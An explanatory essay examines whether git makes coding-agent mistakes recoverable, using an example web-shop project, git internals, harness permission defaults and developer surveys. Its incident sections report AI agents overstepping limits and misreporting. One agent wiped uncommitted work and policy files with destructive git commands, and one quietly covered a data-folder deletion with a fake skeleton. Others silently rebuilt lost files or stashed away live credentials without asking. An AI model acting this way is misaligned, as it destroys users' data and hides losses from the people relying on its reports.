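# Belief that git version control makes coding-agent mistakes recoverable

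## What git stores and what must hold for it to undo a mistake

Git is a version control system, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files so that developers can compare them and go back to earlier ones. A coding agent is a language model that completes software tasks for a developer by repeatedly editing files and running commands. Developers who use the two together often count on git to undo the agent's mistakes. They reason that if the agent deletes a file or rewrites a module badly, git still has the old version, so little damage can be permanent.

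This belief can mean that git can restore anything an agent breaks (the strong form) or only that it can restore files someone has committed, meaning saved as part of a stored snapshot of the project (the weak form). People do not always distinguish the two. Simon Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, a guide for programmers, writes that version control lets developers "investigate and reverse any mistakes" and, in a passage on merging, that "everything in git can always be undone". Later in the guide, he writes more cautiously that an agent can "probably" find lost code if it had been committed or set aside with the command `git stash`. Git's *Undoing Things*, a chapter of the handbook on the project's website, also gives the weak form, stating that anything committed "can almost always be recovered".

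Both forms need testing. Willison's "everything in git" covers less than it seems to, because much of a project folder is not in git and an agent can affect things well outside it. The weak form is much harder to fault, and its interesting cases are the exceptions that "almost" and "probably" allow.

### What an agent can reach

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that carries out its requests and asks the user for permission. Anthropic writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are other well-known harnesses.

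*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents misuse the filesystem, describes the agent loop in detail. The user starts a session in a project folder and describes a task. The harness sends the task to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the call and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can last hundreds of rounds.

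The agent's tools come in two kinds. Built-in tools do fixed jobs, such as reading, writing and searching files. The harness implements these itself, so it can check each call against a policy. The shell tool runs any command, such as `rm` to delete a file, `make` to build a program, or `git` itself. The harness only passes a line of text to the shell. It can compare that line with a list of forbidden patterns, but a pattern that blocks `rm` won't stop a Python script that deletes the same file.

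How much the user sees along the way depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page, the harness asks for explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands. Among the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask by default before a built-in tool writes to a project file, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor write without asking. A sandbox, which restricts the files that a command can touch, is optional in three of the six and missing from OpenCode. Codex CLI and Cursor turn it on by default, but offer to rerun a command without it if the command fails inside. Even when the sandbox works, a command can still damage the files within it, which normally include the project.

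Outside a sandbox, the agent's commands run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this as an advantage, because the agent can help with anything you can do from the command line. But the agent can also delete anything the user could delete from the command line, including git's own data.

### An example project

Suppose a developer keeps a small web shop in one folder, under git. The folder holds:

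- `app.py`, the main program, committed and unchanged since
- `checkout.py`, the payment page, committed this morning and then edited for three hours
- `notes.md`, design notes that nobody has ever added to git
- `.env`, a settings file with passwords in it, and `dev.sqlite3`, a small test database, both of which git has instructions to ignore

The shop's real customer records are in a database on a cloud provider's machines, outside the folder. The program logs in to the database with a password from `.env`.

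The repository is the folder together with its history. The current files on disk are the working tree, and the history is stored beside them in a hidden subfolder named `.git`. When the developer or the agent saves `checkout.py`, only the working tree changes. The new version enters the history only when a person or program runs a git command that puts it there.

### What "git add" and "git commit" write to disk

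Saving a version takes two steps. The first, `git add checkout.py`, copies the full contents of the file into `.git/objects` as an object called a blob. It also updates the staging area, or index, which is a flat list of file paths, each with the ID of the blob that holds its contents. The ID is a cryptographic hash, a long number computed from the contents, so identical contents always get the same ID and altered contents become a new object. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter on git's internals, shows that adding copies of the same file under any names does not make `.git/objects` grow, because git stores the data only once.

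`git add` puts the file into the staging area as it stood when the command ran, so later edits are not included. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* recommends reading the command as "add precisely this content to the next commit" rather than as adding a file to the project once and for all.

The second step, `git commit`, by default records only what is in the staging area, so it leaves out any changes the developer has not staged. It turns the list in the staging area into tree objects, one for each folder, which record names, file types and IDs. Then it writes a commit object with the ID of the top tree, the ID of the previous commit (its parent), the author, the time and a message. The shortcut `git commit -a` stages changes first, but only to files that git already tracks, so it would include `checkout.py` but not `notes.md`.

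A commit is therefore a snapshot of every tracked file rather than a list of changes. Git's description of its data model gives the example of a commit that changes two files in a repository of 1,000. Git writes two new blobs and points to the existing ones for the other 998. To restore an old version of a file, Git looks up its blob and writes out the contents, without reversing edits one by one. The belief is well founded at its core because Git never alters an existing object, and anyone who has the object's ID can recover its exact contents for as long as the object exists.

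The snapshot still holds less than a backup would. Git records whether a file is executable but not its other permissions. It doesn't record empty folders, because the staging area lists files, not folders. If a repository contains another as a submodule, the outer repository stores only the ID of a commit in the inner one, not its files.

### Tracked, untracked and ignored files

Tracked files are those in the last commit plus any that the developer has newly staged. Every other file in the folder is untracked. Ignored files are untracked files whose names match a pattern in `.gitignore`, in a file inside `.git`, or in a personal list that applies to all of a user's projects. A file can therefore be ignored even if no pattern in the project's `.gitignore` matches it.

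Projects deliberately leave some files out of git because build products and logs would clutter the history, and a committed password would reach everyone who copies the repository. Git's manual describes ignored files as "intentionally untracked". Adding `.env` to `.gitignore` after someone has committed it does not stop git from tracking it, because `.gitignore` patterns only affect untracked files.

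In the example project, the short status command `git status -s` prints two lines:

```
 M checkout.py
?? notes.md
```

`M` marks a tracked file with unstaged edits, and `??` marks an untracked file. The other three files do not appear. `app.py` is missing because it matches the last commit, which makes it the safest file in the folder. `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` are missing because git ignores them, and it has no copy of either, so a developer can learn very little about those two files from the status. Staging the whole folder does not help. According to Git's manual, `git add` silently skips ignored files and reports an error only when someone gives it the exact name of one.

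### Branches, HEAD, the reflog and remotes

A branch, such as `main`, is a name that points to a commit. When the developer makes a new commit on the branch, git moves the name to it. Each commit contains the ID of its parent, so git can trace the branch's whole history back from the latest commit. HEAD is git's record of which branch the developer is currently on.

Some commands move a branch to a commit that doesn't descend from its current one, which can leave the old commits unreachable from any branch. A mild example is `git commit --amend`, which people use to fix their latest commit. It writes a new commit with the same parent and moves the branch there. The old commit stays in `.git/objects`, but nothing in the visible history leads to it.

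Each time a branch or HEAD moves, git records the commit ID, the time and a short message in the reflog. Running `git reflog main` lists the commits `main` has pointed to, so the developer can find the lost commit. This is the main reason the handbook can say "almost always". But reflog entries expire, and git may delete objects that it cannot reach from any branch, other reference or remaining reflog entry.

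The reflog records the movements of branches and of HEAD. Three hours of uncommitted edits to `checkout.py` move neither, so they leave no entry. The reflog also exists only in the local repository.

A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. `git push` sends it the commits, trees and blobs from a branch that it doesn't already have. Uncommitted edits, untracked files and reflogs stay on the developer's machine. A push fails if the remote branch contains commits that the local branch does not, which protects other people's work, but a force-push overrides that protection. For the example project, a remote would protect against the loss of the `.git` folder, but only for work that had been pushed.

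The local history needs protecting because it is, as Willison puts it, "just files on disk after all". Git never alters an object, but another program can still delete the folder that holds the objects.

### What a restore reads back

Suppose the agent deletes `app.py`. When the developer runs `git restore app.py`, git finds the file's entry in the staging area, looks up the blob and writes its contents to disk, so the restored file is identical to the deleted one. Git's manual for the command gives a similar example, in which a user deletes `hello.c` by mistake and restores it this way.

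If the agent deletes `checkout.py`, the same command runs without an error and restores this morning's version. The three hours of edits are missing because they were never staged or committed. If the developer had run `git add` after two hours, the restored file would lack only the third hour's edits. A restore also overwrites whatever is on disk, so running it while `checkout.py` was still intact would erase the edits too.

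By default, then, a restore reads the staging area and not the last commit. This makes a practical difference when an agent edits a file badly and goes on to run git commands of its own. The right command for getting `app.py` back depends on how far the agent went:

| What the agent did after the bad edit | Where the good version still is | Command that brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Staging area and last commit | `git restore app.py` |
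| Ran `git add` | Last commit | `git restore --source=HEAD app.py` |
| Ran `git add` and `git commit` | The commit before the last | `git restore --source=HEAD~1 app.py` |

In the second and third cases, a plain `git restore app.py` would write the agent's bad version to disk. The command in the second row leaves the bad version in the staging area, ready to go into the next commit, unless the developer adds `--staged --worktree`. This isn't hard for someone who knows git well, but they need to know which commands the agent ran.

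For `notes.md`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3`, the command fails because there is no blob to read. `git rm`, which deletes a tracked file and stages the deletion, has a safeguard against this kind of loss. It won't delete a file with changes that no commit contains unless the user forces it, because such data "can't be recovered from Git", according to Git's handbook. The shell's `rm` makes no such check, and an agent with a shell tool can use either.

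### Five recovery conditions

Git can undo an agent's mistake only if five conditions hold at once. The list is meant to organize the problem and does not come from git's documentation.

1. Git tracked the file. `notes.md`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` fail here.
2. Someone had committed the good version. `checkout.py` passes for this morning's version and fails for everything since.
3. The history survives, either in the local `.git` folder or in a remote that has the commits in question.
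4. The effect stayed inside the repository. If the agent deletes rows from the hosted customer database, restoring every file in the folder will not bring back one of them.
5. Someone notices the damage and knows which version to restore.

The second condition is not strict, because git also stores staged and stashed versions in `.git/objects` and can often return them even if the developer never committed them. But the staging area holds only one ordinary version of each file, and the next `git add` of that file replaces it.

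The conditions can also fail together. A command that deletes the whole project folder deletes both the working tree and `.git`. Recovering even `app.py`, which met the first two conditions, then depends on whether anyone had pushed it to a remote.

The strong form of the belief assumes that all five of these conditions hold. The weak form covers the first two, provided that "committed" describes a version and not a file. `checkout.py` is a committed file in the ordinary sense, but the last three hours of changes to it are not in any commit. The weak form's hedges cover part of the third condition. It does not cover the fifth, which depends more on the developer than on git, because a good version three commits back doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed that the current one is wrong.

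## Why developers trust git to undo agent mistakes, and how that bears on what they approve

Advice to use git with a coding agent usually contains two claims. The first is that a commit gives the developer a state to return to, which is true as long as the five recovery conditions hold. The second is that a developer who can go back can safely let the agent do more. This second claim is about developers' behavior, and it matters because an approval prompt is often the last check before a command runs. If using git makes developers approve requests more freely in general, they will also more freely approve requests that touch `.env` or the hosted customer database, which git can't restore.

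### Guides that teach git as undo

Willison says that because everything in git can be undone, there is "minimal risk in trying new things". He is discussing ways to merge branches, which work on commits, so the advice is reasonable in context. He also tells readers that they no longer need to memorize git commands, because agents can use them. He himself could never remember the command that undoes the latest commit. A developer who works this way relies on git to keep the old version and on the agent to restore it.

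*Git Is Undo for AI (and Memory It Can Read Back)*, a lesson in a free course on AI coding, goes further. Its author teaches a loop of four steps:

1. Get the project working.
2. Commit it.
3. Let the AI try anything, however risky.
4. If the result is good, commit again. If not, run `git restore` to go back to the commit from step 2.

The author estimates that with the loop, a bad change means throwing away five minutes of work instead of retyping an hour of it. In one exercise, students ask for an aggressive refactor, paste the result over a file without reading it, and then undo it with one command. The author wants them to notice how little effort that took. In later lessons the AI edits their files directly, opens pull requests and eventually runs unattended, and students "can say yes to all of it" because they can undo the changes.

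Meyer (2026), in *Git Is Your Seat Belt When You Build With AI*, describes the same effect among people learning to build software with AI. He writes that their fear of the AI drops by seventy percent once they have git, and that they then take full steps instead of taking half a step and checking it for a long time. Ivan, in *How to Recover AI Coding Mistakes*, a post promoting a snapshot tool called mrq, also considers the bigger benefit psychological, because users who know they can recover can stop scoping their prompts carefully and try the aggressive approach first.

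Ivan has a product to sell, Meyer gave no source for his seventy percent, and neither measured anything. But these guides both predict that developers will relax and recommend that they do.

### What the guides get wrong about git's coverage

Relaxing is wise only if git covers what the developer thinks it covers, and the guides are unreliable on this point.

*Git Is Undo for AI (and Memory It Can Read Back)* warns that a single local repository is not a backup, that `git restore` permanently discards uncommitted edits, and that git can't recover ideas the AI never wrote to disk. The lesson ends by asking students to explain "the one thing Git can't recover", and the expected answer is anything that never reached the disk. But in the web shop project, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` are both on disk, and git can't recover either. The author treats untracked, uncommitted and committed as the only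 states a change can be in, which leaves out ignored files. The stated limits also omit databases and cloud services.

The last step of the loop has a smaller flaw. The author says `git restore` returns a file to the last commit "byte for byte", but it doesn't if the agent has already staged its bad version. The command also leaves behind any new files the agent created. Neither problem is likely in the lesson, where students paste code by hand, but an agent with a shell can cause both in a single turn.

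Meyer published his tutorial in April 2026 and revised it on 30 September. The two versions differ a good deal in what they promise:

| Subject | Meyer, April | Meyer, September |
|---|---|---|
| What git brings back | Any earlier state, "without losing anything" | Earlier versions of tracked files |
| Databases and external actions | No warning | Git doesn't protect them, so they need their own backups |
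| Abandoning an experiment | Delete the branch, and the original "was never touched" | Deleting the branch doesn't remove unsaved changes or undo database actions |
| Effect on the user | Fear falls by seventy percent | Git "can take pressure out of experimenting" |

Meyer did include one warning in the April version, telling readers not to ask Claude to "undo that" because it might run `git reset --hard`, which deletes uncommitted changes. He advised them to do rollbacks themselves, which is nearly the opposite of Willison's advice to let the agent handle git.

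Meyer writes in his change log that he limited the recovery claim to versioned files and removed unsupported figures. But he left the opening paragraph almost unchanged. It describes an AI session after which "something in the database structure is different" and presents git as the simple protection. Git could restore the script that changed the database, if someone had committed it, but it could not undo the change to the database itself.

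Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, is more careful. In version 1.1, from November, he lists what git does not cover:

- untracked files
- external databases and services
- values held in secret managers
- actions taken in a browser
- published pages
- local configuration that `.gitignore` excludes

He tells readers to plan recovery for the whole workflow. Before they approve a command they didn't write, he wants them to ask whether it is reversible, which files or accounts it touches, and whether they could get the same information without changing anything. Developers who assume a command is reversible because the folder is under git skip the first question.

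Even so, Soldani made two basic git mistakes in version 1.0, from August. His sample `.gitignore` had a comment on the same line as each pattern. Git treats `#` as the start of a comment only at the beginning of a line, so it read every line as a pattern that matched no file. A reader who copied the sample would have believed git was ignoring `.env`, and the next `git add .` would have staged the passwords in it. In the same chapter, he had readers inspect their staged changes before staging anything, so they saw an empty diff and then committed without a review. Soldani has corrected both mistakes and now tests every sample `.gitignore` automatically.

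These mistakes are about which files git ignores and what the staging area holds, which determine whether git can restore a file. Soldani checks his statements about Claude Code line by line against Anthropic's documentation. If he can still publish mistakes about git, ordinary users probably don't have a very reliable sense of what it can restore.

### The same assumption in prompts and default settings

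Toolmakers also rely on the idea that developers can reverse file edits. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, printed the full system prompt of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model at the start of a session, has a safety section that lets the model "freely take local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests". The model must ask before doing anything hard to reverse, such as deleting files, force-pushing, running `git reset --hard` or overwriting uncommitted changes.

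In the web shop project, these rules conflict when the agent rewrites a function in `checkout.py` that the developer has changed but not committed. The agent may edit files freely, but it needs confirmation to overwrite uncommitted changes. The model would have to check the file's status in git first to detect the conflict. Running tests raises a similar problem if the test suite resets `dev.sqlite3`.

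Another rule forbids the model to commit unless the user explicitly asks. The rule makes sense because developers care about what enters their history. But the agent can still edit freely, and the user has to make or request the commits that would make those edits reversible. If the user doesn't, several rounds of changes can pile up with no version stored between them.

OpenDev doesn't depend on git alone, since it keeps its own log of file operations and has an `/undo` command. Still, Bui has OpenDev load the git workflow instructions only in a repository but sets no such condition for the sentence about reversible edits, so the model receives that sentence even in a folder without git.

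Anthropic makes a similar assumption in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file writes and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a review and because these edits are "reviewable via version control". Shell commands and file operations outside the project do go to the classifier, and its default rules block actions that cause irreversible losses, such as force-pushing over history or mass-deleting cloud storage.

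An exception is safe only if the developer can both review and reverse the edits it covers. The developer can do both for `app.py`. For `checkout.py`, `git diff` mixes the agent's edits with the developer's own, and git has no copy of the file from just before the agent changed it. `notes.md` is listed as untracked both before and after an edit, so the status output doesn't change, and `.env` isn't listed at all. The exception applies to the whole folder, although what git can show or restore varies from file to file.

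The human review that auto mode replaces may not have been much stricter. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of manual prompts.

OpenAI ties permissions to git most directly. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex checks at launch whether a folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands inside the project without asking. If it isn't, Codex recommends read-only mode, in which the agent needs approval to do either. The default sandbox also makes the `.git` folder read-only, which helps protect the stored history.

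OpenAI describes a check for version control but doesn't mention a check for commits or uncommitted edits. By that description, a developer who ran `git init` in the shop folder but never committed anything would get the more permissive recommendation, even though git would have no saved version of any file. The presence of git therefore changes what the agent may do without asking, whatever the developer believes about git.

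### Why it can be sensible to check less

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. The standard example is drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

Risk compensation needn't be foolish. Suppose that reading a request properly costs a developer *c* minutes, that the request is harmful with probability *p*, and that the harm would take *L* minutes to repair. If a careful reading always catches the problem, it is worth the time when

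*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose reading a request takes one minute (*c*) and the chance of a bad edit is 1% (*p*). If a bad edit would destroy three hours of work, the expected loss is 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 minutes, so the developer should read the request. If git can restore the file in five minutes, the expected loss is only 0.05 minutes, so reading takes more time than it saves. The numbers are invented, but the tutorials recommend this reasoning, and it is correct for `app.py`.

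Trust in git becomes a problem when the developer extends it to the uncommitted edits in `checkout.py`. The expected loss is still 1.8 minutes, but the developer will act as if it were 0.05. The error is in the estimate of *L*, so a better understanding of what git covers would fix it without making the developer more cautious in general.

The formula also assumes that the developer notices the harm. Git makes it easy to undo a change, but a developer who approves the change without reading it may miss the best chance to see that it needs undoing.

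### What developers report about undo and approval

Two surveys from 2026 come close to testing whether developers behave this way. In one, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among respondents, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow deletion than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Some 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment.

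Risk compensation predicts this pattern. But people may respond differently to git, which restores files after a mistake, than to an isolated environment, which limits what an agent can reach. Salerno and colleagues report no separate survey figure for git or backups.

P12, the only interviewee described as relying on git, reads permission requests and approves them by hand, which "really is exhausting". When an agent wants to delete something, P12 asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. P12 keeps backups and uses git in case of a mistake. An agent once asked P12 for permission to delete the C drive, which may help explain the caution. P12 is only one person, but the example shows that a developer can trust git and still read the prompts. Some other participants would not let an agent perform git operations on its own.

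Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider whether they can undo an action as well as what type of action it is. They suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back. The suggestion is sensible, but their numbers support the conclusion only indirectly. Developers may resist deletion because it is hard to undo, or because it is so rarely part of the task they set. In the same survey, 67.3% were less likely to approve requests that didn't fit the task.

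Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked separately about reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. The figure among the other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference, so careful code review was a poor guide to how closely a developer looked at actions.

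Many developers seem to take the most care over the part of the agent's work that is easiest to undo. Code review covers changes to source files, which git can often restore. Actions such as changing a production database or sending data to an outside service can have effects that git never recorded.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy make up for it with other precautions. In 48 of 77 pairings of a development activity with an action type, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. In 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard, autonomy had no significant association with use of the safeguard. Under risk compensation, safeguards would make developers comfortable with more autonomy, so the two should tend to rise together. The lack of association is only weak evidence against this, because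 the most common safeguards (approval requirements, access limits and extra human review) prevent damage rather than undo it, and Wu and colleagues caution that a non-significant result doesn't rule out a relationship.

Developers who inspected diffs, a habit closely linked to git, were less likely to approve destructive commands, privileged commands and three other sensitive types of action without scrutiny. A diff may give people something concrete to check, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or careful people may both inspect diffs and scrutinize what they approve. Either way, developers who use git to read changes may behave quite differently from those who use it only to undo them.

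Among developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or bad practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is only an association, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling developers about git's limits would by itself change what they approve.

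When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 34 of the 175 usable answers (19%) mentioned reversibility. One respondent wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". These developers say they would delegate more if undo were better, which would be risk compensation. They seem to want more than git already gives them. Reliability came up in 66% of answers, so undo is less central to developers' own accounts than the tutorials suggest. But the question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention reversibility may still care about it.

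None of this evidence measures whether trusting git makes developers approve agent actions less carefully. The tutorials contain only advice and anecdotes, the surveys report only self-reports and associations, and neither survey compared developers who rely on git with those who don't. There is more direct evidence for other explanations. A third of the permission respondents in Salerno and colleagues' study said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee described skipping all review to meet a deadline three hours away.

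An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign developers to work in either a fully committed repository or a folder without git, show both groups the same requests, and record what they approved and how long they spent reading. Some of the requests should have effects that git can't reverse, such as deleting rows from a hosted database. If the git group approved more of those as well, git would be making developers more confident even about actions it can't undo. Usage logs would be a poor substitute, at least for Codex, which recommends looser permissions in version-controlled folders. Developers who follow that recommendation see fewer requests there.

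## Untracked and ignored files

Git has no copy of `notes.md`, `.env` or `dev.sqlite3`, because nobody has ever staged them. That does no harm while the files are still on disk. But an agent can delete them in several ways, including with git commands that look like routine tidying.

### Why valuable files end up outside git

Losing much of what git ignores does no harm because a command can regenerate it, but `.gitignore` often also lists files that no command can reproduce. One is `.env`, where developers keep information such as the connection string of a production database, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Others are local databases, datasets and pictures uploaded by users, which developers keep out of git because they are large or change constantly, and git would store every committed version.

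Other valuable files are untracked without being ignored. `notes.md` is private, and its owner never saw a reason to add it. New source files are untracked because they are new, and an agent can create many of them in a session without committing any. If it spends an hour building a refund feature in a new `refunds` folder, git has none of that work until someone stages it.

### Plain deletion

`rm notes.md .env dev.sqlite3` deletes all three files, and git can't restore any of them. `rm -rf *` deletes everything in the shop folder except `.env` and `.git`, because the shell's `*` normally skips names that begin with a dot. The developer could then restore `app.py` and this morning's `checkout.py`, but not the notes or the test database.

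An agent can delete files by running a command that doesn't mention deletion. In *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a forum post from July 2026, a Cursor user describes losing an ignored folder called `data` when the agent ran `deno test`. The code behind the test called a function that deletes files without sending them to the Recycle Bin, then created a plausible-looking skeleton of the folder, so later test runs worked. No diff showed the loss. When the agent eventually found files missing, it rebuilt them and carried on with its task.

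Files may also disappear without any command from the agent. In *Cursor delete files*, from June 2026, a user reports that untracked files went missing several times after Cursor stopped responding. The user had no logs and could not reproduce the problem, so the cause is uncertain. Cursor's staff thought it looked more like a fault in restoring saved state than a shell deletion, and wrote that they knew of a pattern of untracked files disappearing after a window reload.

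### What "git clean" deletes

`git clean` deletes files that git does not track. By default, it deletes nothing without the `-f` option. This protects a person who types the command carelessly, but an agent can include `-f` from the start.

In the shop folder, `git clean -f` deletes `notes.md` but leaves `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` because it skips ignored files by default. Some tutorials, such as Akande's *Recovering Deleted Files From Your Git Working Tree*, wrongly say that `-f` deletes ignored files too. Without `-d`, the command does not normally enter untracked folders, so `refunds` also survives. `git clean -f -d` deletes it along with the hour's work inside.

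Two more options delete ignored files. `git clean -f -x` turns off the usual ignore rules and deletes `notes.md`, `.env` and `dev.sqlite3`. `git clean -f -X` deletes only ignored files, so it removes `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` but leaves `notes.md`. Git's documentation suggests `-X` for rebuilding everything from scratch while keeping "manually created files". That works only if the ignored files are all build products, but the developer wrote `.env` by hand, so an agent could follow the documentation to fix a stale build and delete the shop's passwords.

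The dry run, `git clean -n`, prints what the command would remove without deleting anything. It is a good safeguard if it is run with the same options as the real command. `git clean -n` on its own lists `notes.md` but not `.env`, so it does not show that `git clean -f -x` would delete both. The user can also protect a file by name. For example, `git clean -f -x -e .env` keeps the passwords but still deletes the notes and the database.

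### What "git stash" removes from disk

`git stash` saves uncommitted changes and returns tracked files to their state at the last commit. In the shop it would store the three hours of edits to `checkout.py` and restore this morning's version. By default it neither stores nor removes untracked files.

`git stash -u` also stores `notes.md` and then deletes it from the folder. `git stash -a` does the same to `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` too. Git's manual describes this deletion as cleaning up with `git clean`. The deletion is intentional. In *stash*, the change that added `-u` to git, Caldwell wanted a pristine folder for running release scripts, followed by `git stash pop` to bring everything back.

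A stash is much safer than `git clean` because git saves a copy of each file before deleting it. But a program that needs the file will still fail until someone restores it.

### When "git reset --hard" reaches an untracked file

`git reset --hard` makes the tracked files match a chosen commit, which destroys uncommitted edits to them. It usually leaves untracked files alone. Junio Hamano, git's maintainer, has explained that nothing happens to a file that is in neither the last commit nor the staging area. But if someone has staged a new file without committing it, the command deletes it from disk. Staging `notes.md` would therefore put it at risk of deletion, although the staged copy would stay in `.git/objects` for a while and an expert could probably recover it.

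The exception is an untracked file located where Git needs to write a tracked one. Git's current manual warns that `git reset --hard` "may overwrite untracked files", and an earlier version said that untracked files or folders in the way "are simply deleted".

Suppose the shop's first few commits included `.env` before a colleague noticed, stopped tracking it and added it to `.gitignore`. Months later, an agent looking for the origin of a bug runs `git reset --hard` to one of those early commits. Git overwrites the current `.env` with the old one, and the current passwords were never in any commit. When the agent resets forward to the latest commit, git deletes `.env` because the file is tracked in the old commit but absent from the latest one.

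The table shows what each command does when run in the original shop folder, where `notes.md` is untracked and the other two files are ignored.

| Command | `notes.md` | `.env` and `dev.sqlite3` | Copy left in git |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm notes.md .env dev.sqlite3` | Deleted | Deleted | None |
| `git clean -n` | Stays, listed | Stay, not listed | None |
| `git clean -f` or `-f -d` | Deleted | Stay | None |
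| `git clean -f -x` | Deleted | Deleted | None |
| `git clean -f -X` | Stays | Deleted | None |
| `git stash -u` | Removed | Stay | `notes.md`, in the stash |
| `git stash -a` | Removed | Removed | All three, in the stash |
| `git reset --hard` to the last commit | Stays | Stay | None |

Ignoring a file protects it from `git clean -f` and `git stash -u`, but not from the stronger forms, `git clean -fx` and `git stash -a`. It also means that `git status` won't report the file as missing if it is deleted.

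### Live credentials stashed on a Raspberry Pi

The difference between untracked and ignored files determined the outcome of a case from March 2026. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, Kunze (2026) reports that he knows little git and leaves it to Cursor's agent. He developed his application on a Windows PC and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that he reached over the network. A push from the PC to the Pi had failed because the Pi's working tree wasn't clean. It had modified and deleted files, stray copies and several untracked credential files that the application needed to run.

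Kunze asked the agent for "git and sync". The agent logged in to the Pi and ran:

```
git stash push -u -m 'pre-sync 2026-03-22 PC merge'
```

The agent then pushed successfully from the PC. Both machines had the same version of the main branch, as Kunze had asked, but the credential files were no longer on the Pi's disk. No git command had failed, so an agent that judged its work by the push would have had no reason to look further. Kunze had expected the agent to inspect both machines and ask about anything unclear. He points out that `-u` skips ignored files, so a line in `.gitignore` would have kept the credentials in place.

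Kunze describes the files as deleted, which is true of the disk, but git still had them. A stash entry is a commit, with other commits as its parents:

```
stash@{0}      tracked files as they stood on disk
stash@{0}^1    the last commit before the stash
stash@{0}^2    the staging area
stash@{0}^3    the untracked files
```

The third parent exists only if the stash included untracked files. Cursor's staff told Kunze to run `git stash apply` on the Pi, or to extract single files with `git show stash@{0}^3:` followed by the path. Extraction is probably better here, because applying the whole stash would bring back the stray copies and old edits that had blocked the push, possibly with conflicts. But `git show` restores only a file's contents, so Kunze would have to set its permissions again, which matters for credentials.

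People who don't know about the third parent can mistake a stashed file for a lost one. In *Bug report*, Aly (2025), who described himself as the best git user in his company, told git's developers that `git stash -u` had lost a file. `git stash show` hadn't listed it, and `git stash pop` had failed to restore it because a file with the same name now existed. Another contributor pointed him to the third parent and to `git stash branch`, which creates a branch at the commit where the stash was made and restores the stash there. Aly withdrew the complaint as a false alarm but asked for `git stash show` to include untracked files by default. Hamano tended to agree. The default had not changed as of version 2.56, from September 2026.

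The copy can also be lost if the agent later runs `git stash drop` or `git stash clear`, which remove the entry from the list, after which git may eventually delete its contents. Git's manual gives a command for finding dropped stashes, but it searches for "WIP", which git puts in the default message. The agent on the Pi had written its own message, so that search would have missed the stash.

Cursor's staff expected the credentials to be recoverable, and the way git builds a stash supports that expectation. The thread closed 22 days after their reply without Kunze saying whether he got the files back.

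### Parallel subagents and policy files that nobody had committed

*Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* (Prejsnar, August 2026) describes a loss that git was much less likely to reverse. Prejsnar had asked Cursor's agent to restructure a Java program for checking prices, and to continue until it had finished all the many parts of the plan. The working tree already held substantial uncommitted work.

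The agent started several subagents to work on parts of a task in parallel. They worked in the same folder and overwrote one another's changes. According to Prejsnar, the recovery attempts then used destructive git commands, which wiped out earlier uncommitted work and a set of policy files (the project's instructions for AI agents) that nobody had ever committed. The agent rewrote the missing work without stopping to report the loss. This used a considerable number of tokens and left the project only partly reconstructed.

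Prejsnar is less exact than Kunze about which commands ran, writing only that `git reset --hard` and cleanup in the style of `git clean` "were reported". If the policy files were untracked, a reset to the last commit would have left them in place, so `git clean` more likely deleted them. People often run the two commands together. Hunkeler (2024), in *Suggestion for Git docummntation Book*, told git's developers that various places online recommend `git clean -f -d` after a reset, because the reset leaves new files behind. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants an untouched copy of the last commit, but in a folder with valuable untracked files, it means losing those files as well as the changes the reset discards.

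Cursor's staff accepted the account and blamed the combination of unattended commands and subagents that shared one folder. They wrote that work lost to either command "usually can't come back through git". The agent on the Raspberry Pi was also trying to get a clean working tree, but it happened to use a command that stores files before deleting them.

### Why committing everything is not the answer

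If Prejsnar's policy files contained nothing secret, someone could have safely committed them before the session. The same goes for the new code in `refunds` and perhaps for `notes.md`. `.env` is different, because a push would share its passwords along with the code. Deleting the file in the next commit doesn't help, because anyone with a copy of the repository can still recover the passwords from the earlier commit, just as the developer can recover an old `app.py`.

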